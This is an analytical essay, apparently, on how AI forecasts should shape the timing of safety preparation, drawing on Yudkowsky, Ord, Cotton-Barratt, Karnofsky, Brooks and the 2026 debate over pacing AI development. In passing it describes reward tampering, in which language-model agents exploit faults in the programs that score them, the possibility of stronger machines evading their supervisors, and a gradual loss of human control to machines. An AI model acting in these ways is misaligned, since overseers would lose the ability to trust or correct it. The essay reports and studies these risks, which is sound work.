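| Hurry | 10% | 90% | 90% | 54% |
| Wait | 30% | 70% | 70% | 63% |

Given the same dates, someone who believes superintelligence always turns out well should hurry, but someone who believes careful work improves the odds this much should wait, even though waiting makes the war three times as likely.

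### Why he changed his mind

In 1998 Yudkowsky held something close to the first of these beliefs. He contributed to Hanson's collection too, and warned readers that his first allegiance was to the Singularity, not to humanity. He argued that moral questions have true answers, and that a superhuman intelligence would be better than people at finding them and would act on what it found. If the Singularity was evil, he thought, the machines would notice and stop. But he acknowledged that he could be "suicidally wrong" if morality is not a matter of truth.

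Nick Bostrom, in the same collection, made the objection that Yudkowsky later accepted. He argued that a superintelligence would keep whatever basic goals its makers gave it, because becoming more intelligent would give it no reason to replace them. He thought a superintelligence could have the sole aim of turning the universe into as many park benches as possible. This did not much worry him at the time, because he could not see why anybody would build such a machine, and he expected unintended goals only if the makers made a serious mistake.

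Yudkowsky reversed his position over the next few years. He came to think that people should expect a mistake of this kind, because nearly all possible goals lead to a world without people and nobody knows how to specify the right ones. In essays published in 2008, he called his old belief that intelligence brings goodness a basic error. He has asked readers to treat everything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person who also happens to be named" Eliezer Yudkowsky. The Singularity Institute, which he had helped found in 2000 to build a seed AI, turned to studying how to make one safe. In 2023 he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to the largest training runs, and in 2025 he and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

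His reversal is better evidence of what divides the two sides than any dispute between different people, because so many of his other beliefs stayed the same. He still believed that superhuman machines were possible, that they might come soon and that they would quickly become far more powerful than people. But he no longer assumed that they would be good, so he gave up the argument for building them quickly.

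The other part of Yudkowsky's case has also failed. Sixteen years after the date he gave, nobody has built the kind of self-replicating nanotechnology he feared. Joy, who thought the key breakthrough quite likely within twenty years, was wrong too. If Yudkowsky's group had been able to rush out a superhuman machine by 2010, they would have accepted all the risks of haste to escape a war that was not coming. Anyone who wants to hurry towards one dangerous technology as protection from another has to predict the arrival of both correctly.

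### Those who doubted that it would be sudden

Joy told Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer whose judgement he respected, about his fears. Hillis did not dispute the date, but answered that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Several contributors to Hanson's collection also accepted that human-level machines would come, but doubted that the world would then change suddenly.

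Hanson's own objection came from economics. He argued that if engineers became twice as intelligent, or thought twice as fast, their work would become cheaper and the economy would jump once, but growth would not have to be faster afterwards. He also thought research gets harder once people have made the easiest improvements. Average intelligence test scores had risen a good deal during the twentieth century, and computers had made engineers much more capable, yet Moore's law had not sped up.

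Max More thought it strange that so many people doubted human-level AI while so few doubted the step from there to superhuman intelligence. He expected human-level AI to arrive eventually, but saw no reason it would find that step easy, since people already have human-level intelligence and have not managed it. Even a very fast mind, he argued, would have to wait for its experiments, raise money, and work with companies and people who move at the ordinary pace. He therefore predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity", in which great improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

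More was probably right about the waiting, but his case was weaker when he argued that one superintelligence, or a few, would make little difference. Once a company has trained a program it can run many copies, so the first superhuman machine may soon be one of thousands. He accepted that millions of fast minds working together would bring impressively rapid improvements.

Alexander Chislenko, who worked on models of future economies, argued in the same collection that better hardware alone would achieve little. He reasoned that if programmers could imitate a small insect in 1998, then forty years later, with a million times the memory and speed, they would have "a lot of very fast insects". This was a reasonable view of the programs of his day, but it has held up poorly because neural networks gained new abilities as they grew and did not just get faster.

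If the doubters are right, a near date is less frightening, because people will have years after the first human-level machine to see what goes wrong and respond. But a slow arrival has its own danger. The passage that troubled Joy most in Kurzweil's book describes people who let machines make more and more decisions because the machines decide better. Eventually society becomes so complicated that only the machines can run it, and switching them off would amount to suicide. This could happen gradually, without any machine seizing power. Kurzweil was quoting Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, who had killed three people and seriously injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called Kaczynski criminally insane but still thought the argument deserved an answer. Hillis's remark that people would get used to the changes does not answer it, because Kaczynski thought people would lose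 control by getting used to them.

### The same dispute with a few years left

By 2026 the people who build the most advanced systems were having this argument themselves. The letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared that July, and Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed in September. Amodei had written in January that powerful AI could be one or two years away, and his essay asked for a slowdown that would give "an extra year or two".

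This request is much more modest than Joy's. A two-year delay would add only a tenth to a wait of twenty years, and few people would think it worth a political fight. But if the machine would otherwise arrive in two years, the same delay would double the time left to prepare. A short delay is therefore worth more when the date is near, provided that people have something useful to do with the time.

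Amodei proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among the companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, a step a company can take without anyone else's agreement. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman agreed that frontier AI development needs to be paced and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment, and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Evaluators may find dangers that a company has missed or would prefer not to disclose, but they slow progress only if someone acts on the findings.

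Other powerful people saw no need for a general slowdown. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry did not need one and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. He had written in 2025 that superintelligence was "now in sight", so his view did not depend on a distant date. CBS News reported that President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

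Zuckerberg's example shows that a company can delay one product by itself. But it may not be able to slow down for a year or two while its rivals continue, because customers, staff and investors would have time to leave. Vinge expected competition to defeat any such attempt, and Amodei's plan can succeed only if the other companies, and eventually other countries, slow down too.

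## Does a modest chance within twenty years justify acting now?

Amodei asked for a slowdown when he thought powerful AI might be a year or two away. Long before that, others had argued for preparing because superhuman machines might arrive within twenty years and might be dangerous. They said the chance of both was too large to ignore, even if neither was probable. Their argument has five premises.

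1. Superintelligence could cause harm that nobody can undo.
2. Working out how to prevent this harm will take many years.
3. People can't leave the work until the machine exists.
4. There is a real chance that the machine will arrive within about twenty years.
5. Only people working now can prepare for an early arrival, while people born later can still prepare for a late one.

If all five are true, some people should start now, even if they expect the machine in fifty years. How many people should start and how much they should spend are separate questions.

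The third premise depends on how long takeoff lasts. A takeoff of hours would leave no time for research, but one of decades would let people do part of the work on the first human-level machines. The second premise has the least evidence. Nobody has made a superintelligence safe, so nobody knows how long it takes.

Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), treats this ignorance as a reason to start early. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, he argues, people would start an emergency project at once rather than wait until 2068, because nobody could say in advance how long a solution would take. When to worry therefore depends on how long preparation takes as well as on the date of the danger.

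The asteroid is an easier case than superintelligence. Astronomers would know the date and the damage, and engineers would know roughly how to deflect it. A closer comparison would be an asteroid that had a 10% chance of hitting the Earth at some unknown time and that nobody yet knew how to deflect. People would probably still start working on the problem, but they would disagree about how much to spend.

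### Two forecasts with the same median

The median date is a poor guide to when to start preparing, as an example with invented numbers shows. Ruth and Tom both think there is a 50% chance of superintelligence within fifty years, but they disagree about how likely it is in the earlier decades. Preparation takes twenty-five years.

| Chance of arrival (invented figures) | Ruth | Tom |
|---|---|---|
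| Within 20 years | 2% | 15% |
| Within 25 years | 3% | 20% |
| Within 35 years | 10% | 30% |
| Within 50 years | 50% | 50% |

If work begins today, Ruth's forecast gives a 3% chance that the machine arrives before the preparation is complete, and Tom's gives 20%. If work begins in ten years, the chances rise to 10% and 30%. Tom could move his median to a hundred years without changing either of his figures, as long as his chances for the first thirty-five years stayed the same.

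Tom's 15% chance of such a machine within twenty years does not by itself justify starting today. If preparation takes 25 years and is worthless until it is complete, it cannot help with a machine that arrives within twenty. Starting today instead of in ten years then helps only if the machine arrives between year 25 and year 35. Tom gives that a 10% chance and Ruth gives it 7%, so they have almost equally good reasons to start now.

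The early years matter more if unfinished preparation still prevents some harm. Suppose preparation that is 40% complete prevents 40% of the harm, and every year within each period of the table is equally likely. Averaged over all possible dates, starting today leaves 1.3% of the harm unprevented on Ruth's forecast and 9.5% on Tom's. Waiting ten years raises these to 3.7% and 18%. The increase is 2.4 percentage points for Ruth and 8.5 for Tom, so he has about three and a half times as much reason to start now.

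For the same reason, Etzioni's poll should not have reassured anyone. If preparation takes twenty-five years, the poll's most popular answer, "more than 25 years", includes both people who should want the work to start almost immediately and people who could leave it to later generations.

### What to do early and what to leave until later

Even someone who accepts the argument may doubt that research on safe machines should come first. In a 2014 essay, Ord asked when people should do different kinds of work against existential risks, which are threats of human extinction or permanent damage to humanity's prospects. He thought people were "nearsighted" about time. A researcher who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may discover that she chose the wrong part of the problem, or that other researchers would have solved it anyway with better tools. Ord found it quite plausible that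 specific research done immediately would have less than a tenth of the expected value it would have if done later.

He thought other kinds of work were more valuable if people did them early. Correcting a wrong course saves more effort the sooner it happens, and skills are useful for longer if people learn them early. An hour spent recruiting people could lead to a hundred hours of work later. He therefore recommended a decade of planning, training and recruitment, with most of the direct research to follow.

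Ord's fourth reason for starting early is that some work has "serial depth", meaning that each stage has to wait for the one before, as builders have to finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next. Adding people can't speed up such work much. But Ord was less certain of this reason than of the others, and the examples he knew from business involved a couple of years at most. If safety research has little serial depth, many people could do it quickly once the danger was close, and the case for starting decades ahead would be much weaker.

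Ord had taken his dates from the medians in Müller and Bostrom's survey, which left twenty-five to thirty-five years. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, asked what would happen if the machine came earlier. He compared extra work on two problems, S (human-level AI arrives within twenty years) and L (it arrives twenty to seventy years from now). Because nobody knew how hard either problem was, he assumed that each doubling of the total work adds the same amount to the chance of success. An extra year of work then does ten times as much good on a problem that will get ten years of work in total as on one that will get a hundred. The value of work on S relative to work on L is

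v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

where p is the chance of facing the problem, n is how relevant today's work will be to it, and r is the total work it will receive. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of these ratios from a few colleagues in Oxford.

| Ratio | Median estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an early arrival, compared with a late one | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work to an early arrival, compared with a late one | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
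| Total work if arrival is late, compared with early | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |

The medians multiply to 3.3. His colleagues thought an early arrival much less likely than a later one, but by their estimates, extra work on the early case was still about three times as valuable, because so few people would have time to work on it.

A second model assumes that work attracts more work, so the total grows exponentially until the machine arrives. An early start then has longer to benefit the later problem, and the median estimates make work on that problem about one and a half times as valuable as work on the early one. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two models. The inputs are also very uncertain. In the first model, combining all the lowest estimates gives 0.12, and combining the highest gives 153. He concluded only that the two kinds of work were of broadly similar value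 and that people might be neglecting the early scenario. Ord accepted the point and added a note to his essay recommending some early direct research as a hedge.

The balance between direct research and recruitment also depends on how early superintelligence might arrive. If superintelligence comes as soon as the AI Futures Project thinks it may, a student who begins a doctorate in AI safety now will finish too late to help. Recruiting her still makes sense as preparation for superintelligence that arrives in 2040.

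### Where the 10% came from

In 2016 Open Philanthropy made the risks of advanced AI a priority, partly because of a forecast in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016) that "transformative AI" had at least a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years. Karnofsky meant AI, not necessarily superintelligent, that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support the 10% figure, and highly confident that it would support at least 1%.

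His main evidence was a long series of conversations about the technical obstacles with three researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They were his friends and early in their careers, and he warned that they did not represent the field. He also looked at the surveys, but suspected that most respondents had answered without much thought. The 10% is therefore a careful personal judgement, and readers who trust his advisers less than he did have little reason to adopt it.

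In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky explained that he chose twenty years because donors often do the most good by supporting a new field while it slowly grows, which can take decades. He therefore considered a danger twenty years away "urgent" for a charity. If the chance in that period had been negligible, he would still have funded the work but given it a lower priority.

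Soon after Legg published his December 2009 forecast, people in an online discussion argued about whether to believe such probabilities. One participant held that so much of the probability lay within the next fifteen years that people were in "serious crunch time", even if the median was 2050. Another agreed that a date fifteen years away would justify gathering money and researchers at once, but did not believe the date. This sceptic suspected a selection effect, since people who expect AI soon are the ones who publish dates, and asked why almost all mainstream scientists behaved as if they had never heard of the chance if it was really so large.

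The first participant answered that scientists seldom look outside their specialities, and that even the most rational ones would not risk their reputations on an idea that sounded so odd. Someone else pointed out that few people change their lives because of something fifteen years away, so behaviour is a poor guide to belief. The sceptic was not persuaded, and thought there was about a 5% chance that the mainstream had missed something so striking.

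Both sides agreed on what a near date would justify, but they disagreed about what the silence of most scientists meant. Later surveys suggest that it meant rather little, since most respondents seem to have had no settled view of the date. The sceptic was still right to distrust the scientists who volunteered forecasts, and the fifteen years passed without a superhuman machine. This hardly settles the argument, because even someone who gave the machine a 15% chance would have thought that outcome more likely.

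### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, a leading machine learning researcher, said that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. In the passage Karnofsky quotes, Ng said that the problem might arise in hundreds or thousands of years, but that it was too far away for him to know how to work on it productively.

Part of this is a forecast, and it has not held up well. Karnofsky could find no systematic argument for such distant dates, and even the question wording that produces the latest dates in the AI Impacts surveys now gives dates in this century. Russell adds that the comparison relies on nobody trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments are spending enormous sums on more capable AI. He thinks their effort is more like a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering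 what anyone will breathe, drink or eat there.

Ng's other point, that he did not know what to do, is harder to answer. If no useful work is possible yet, starting early achieves nothing, however soon superhuman AI arrives. Yudkowsky, in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), replied that several groups had published lists of problems to work on. He advised anyone who thought those lists were worthless to spend two hours by the clock trying to think of something better. He also thought that people who could find no way to prepare should be much more alarmed than they seemed. That is reasonable, but being alarmed does not give researchers useful work to do, so his reply depends on whether the listed problems were worth solving.

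### Brooks on errors in prediction

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former head of MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, thought that most fears about AI came from bad forecasting. In MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017), he listed seven common errors:

- People overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate what it will do in the long run.
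- They imagine future machines as magic, without limits, so that nobody can refute what they claim about them.
- They see a machine perform one task and assume that it has all the abilities a person who could do that task would have.
- They use words such as "learning" for very different abilities, which hides how narrow the machine's version is.
- They extend exponential curves past the point where growth stops.
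- They picture a world that has stayed the same except for one new invention.
- They forget how slowly factories and other businesses replace their equipment.

His example of growth that stopped was the iPod's storage. A $400 iPod held 10 gigabytes in 2002 and 160 in 2007. At that rate, storage would have reached 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the best iPhone that year had 256, because people didn't need more once their music, photographs and videos fitted.

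The error of imagining superintelligence arriving in an otherwise unchanged world matters most to the case for acting now. Brooks argued that people would first live with many less intelligent machines, some of them annoying or unpleasant, and would adapt to them. There might be challenges, but they would not be "sudden and unexpected". If he is right, people can do much of the preparation later, when they have real machines to study.

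Gradual progress helps, because researchers can now study faults in language models that nobody could have studied in 2017. But Brooks assumed that weaker machines would reveal the faults of stronger ones, and that people would correct those faults in time. Researchers can't tell from a machine too weak to evade its supervisors whether a stronger one would try. Companies may also correct only the faults that annoy customers.

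Some of Brooks's evidence is also out of date. He wrote that programs able to label a photograph "people playing Frisbee in a park" had no chance of answering whether a person can eat a Frisbee. Within about six years, chatbots could do both. He called the success of deep learning an isolated event, but several more successes followed. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes him denying in January 2025 that the world was on the verge of replacing scientists with AI programs or eliminating coding as a job. In mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks retired the tables of predictions with dates attached that he had updated every year, partly because many things had gone in directions nobody expected.

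Brooks's warning about slow deployment has held up better, but it concerns the spread of machines through the economy. A single dangerous system in one data centre would not have to wait for factories to buy new equipment. If people underestimate the long run, as Brooks believed they did with AI, that is a reason to take long preparation more seriously.

### Preparing for the wrong kind of machine

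One objection to acting now is that early researchers have to guess what the eventual machine will be like. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who won a grant to study priorities in AI safety, said in his project summary that he did not expect superintelligent systems to have the architectures then in use (Kumar 2016, *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt*). Karnofsky once gave this objection considerable weight. He changed his mind partly because a machine that arrived within twenty years would probably resemble existing ones more closely than a later one would, and partly because he had learned of problems that seemed worth solving whenever it arrived.

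One of these problems was that a machine trained to earn a reward might tamper with the signal that measures the reward instead of doing what its designers wanted. When Karnofsky described this in 2016, his example of a learning system was a program that played Atari games, and nobody had yet invented the transformer. Ten years later, the problem persists despite a complete change of architecture, and language-model agents sometimes exploit faults in the programs that score them.

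Some early solutions have also remained useful. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues trained programs by asking people which of two short clips showed better behaviour, and tried the method on Atari games and simulated robots. OpenAI later used a version of it to train ChatGPT. Other early work has been less obviously useful. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* lists new write-ups on decision theory, which has had little visible influence on how companies train their models. Early work is therefore a gamble, but some of it does carry over from one kind of machine to the next.

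### False alarms, and a warning that everyone accepts

An honest warning about a 15% chance will usually look like a mistake, because in 85 cases out of 100 the machine does not arrive by the forecast date and people remember that somebody worried for nothing. Cotton-Barratt noticed that hindsight makes this worse, because once the danger has failed to appear, even a 1% estimate seems much too high. He thought this discouraged researchers from spending twenty years on the early scenario. He also worried that a large, confident movement would look silly if nothing happened, and that fewer people would then listen to warnings about a later date.

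Researchers can reduce this harm by stating a probability instead of a date, and by choosing work that is useful in both scenarios. They can't eliminate it, since newspapers will turn "a 10% chance by 2036" into "AI by 2036". Karnofsky believed that efforts to publicize the risks had already contributed to inaccurate reporting, which could lead to premature or harmful regulation. The field also has less credibility than it might have had, because its forecasts in the 1960s failed.

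Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that no clear sign would come, which would rule out waiting for one as a way to avoid false alarms. He began with a 1968 experiment in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. Five of eight groups of three neither reacted nor reported it. In related experiments, students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. People look to one another to see whether there is an emergency, while everybody is trying to look calm. Yudkowsky thought a fire alarm works mainly because it lets everyone leave without embarrassment. Smoke under the door is better evidence of a fire, but people can disagree about what it means.

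Eliezer Yudkowsky expected every sign of approaching AGI to be ambiguous, like smoke that may or may not mean a fire. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they achieved it. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% sure that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he supervised one. If the people closest to an invention can be so wrong, others will do worse, because most researchers know less than the leading group, whose knowledge determines progress.

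Yudkowsky also asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, who had agreed that AGI was far away, to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively. One said that programs would not score 80 or 90% on a test of ambiguous pronouns, where the best score was then 50 or 60%. The prediction was only narrowly correct, since a program reached about 70% within months and the best score was about 90% by 2019, soon after the deadline.

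The historical examples show that an invention can arrive sooner than its inventors expect, but not that this usually happens. Simon and Minsky, who were also experts, predicted advances in AI too early. Yudkowsky also thought that people could rarely predict timing confidently more than a year or two ahead, which counts against confident early dates as much as late ones.

Yudkowsky has so far been right that there would be no agreement, since published forecasts still differ by decades. Even a threshold written in advance can be disputed, as METR's review of Anthropic's early-warning threshold showed. But he also expected the heads of major AI groups to keep mocking the worry almost until the end, and several of them now express it themselves, so people can evidently become alarmed without an agreed sign.

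He suggested that people who feel too uncertain to act imagine that everyone else shared their estimate of the date and thought it proper to act on it. If acting would then feel easy, something other than uncertainty about the date was stopping them.

### When the probabilities get very small

Critics sometimes compare the argument with Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely his existence is. If the loss of humanity's whole future is bad enough, even a tiny chance of preventing it seems to justify any expense, and an argument that can justify anything is a bad guide to what to do.

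A 10% chance within twenty years is not tiny, and people insure their houses against much less likely events. The case for acting now also doesn't depend on concern for the far future. Baum (2015), in *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity*, observes that many people care only about the near future, or about themselves and their communities. They would still have reason to act, because a catastrophe within twenty years would kill people they know.

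The objection is stronger when applied to the chance that a particular piece of work will help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that superintelligence has a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years and a 10% chance of killing everyone if it does, for a combined risk of 1%. A research programme costing $100 million has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing this catastrophe. With eight billion people alive, the programme saves 80,000 lives on average, at $1,250 each, which is very good value. But if its chance of success is 1 in a million, it saves 80 lives on average, at $1.25 million each, and the money could do much more good elsewhere. The conclusion therefore depends on the programme's chance of success, which has the least evidence behind it of all these estimates, and nobody can tell which of the two figures is closer.

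Work meant to reduce the risks could also make things worse. In 2016 Karnofsky mentioned that Elon Musk was putting effort and money into OpenAI, then a non-profit, and its attempts to reduce the risks. Six years later OpenAI released ChatGPT and set off a commercial race. If a donor can't tell whether her money will reduce the danger or bring it nearer, higher stakes don't give her a reason to donate, though they do give her a reason to find out which is more likely.

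### Better and worse reasons for caring about a near date

A near date deserves extra weight because the work takes time and may not be finished, and because fewer people can help. Someone born in 2040 could help prepare for a machine that arrives in 2070, but not for one that arrives in 2035. Today's researchers also have a better idea of what a machine built in ten years will look like than of one built in fifty. A smaller reason is that something else may destroy civilisation first, which would waste any preparations for a later machine. If the chance of that is 0.1% a year (another invented number), a danger a hundred years away counts for about 90% as much as the same danger today.

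Personal survival is a weaker reason. A forty-year-old is more likely to be alive in 2046 than in 2126, so she may care more about the earlier date, and so may her children. But a catastrophe in 2126 would kill at least as many people unless the population shrinks, and a government or charity that is supposed to act for everyone should not treat it as less serious just because its current staff will not live to see it.

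A machine expected in three years is easier to imagine and makes a better story than one expected in sixty, but that is a poor reason to act, because vividness makes the harm neither greater nor easier to prevent. Cotton-Barratt thought that people's liking for close, concrete dangers might lead them to put too much work into the early scenario. In 2015 he judged that fear of embarrassment was probably a stronger influence and led them to put in too little. The heads of large companies now predict superintelligence within a few years, so the early scenario is no longer embarrassing, and the balance may have shifted.

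### When a distant date deserves equal concern

Urgency depends on the time until the machine arrives minus the time needed to prepare. If a machine is thirty years away and preparation takes ten, people can wait twenty years before starting. The same is true if it is a hundred years away and preparation takes eighty, so both dates are equally urgent. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay did not expect anyone to solve the problem of giving machines the right values within fifty years, and thought serious work should begin immediately even if superhuman AI was certain not to arrive for another hundred.

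A distant date also deserves as much effort as a near one if early work on it grows. Cotton-Barratt's second model slightly favours the later scenario because new researchers have time to train others. Under his first model, extra work is most valuable where there is little of it relative to the chance that people will need it. In 2015 that was probably the early scenario. If most researchers now plan for machines that arrive before 2030, too few people may be preparing for an arrival in the 2040s.

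Vinge had good reason to prefer a date a thousand years away, because it would leave centuries to spare on almost any estimate of the preparation required. A date a hundred years away would be safe to ignore only if people also knew they could finish preparing in much less time.
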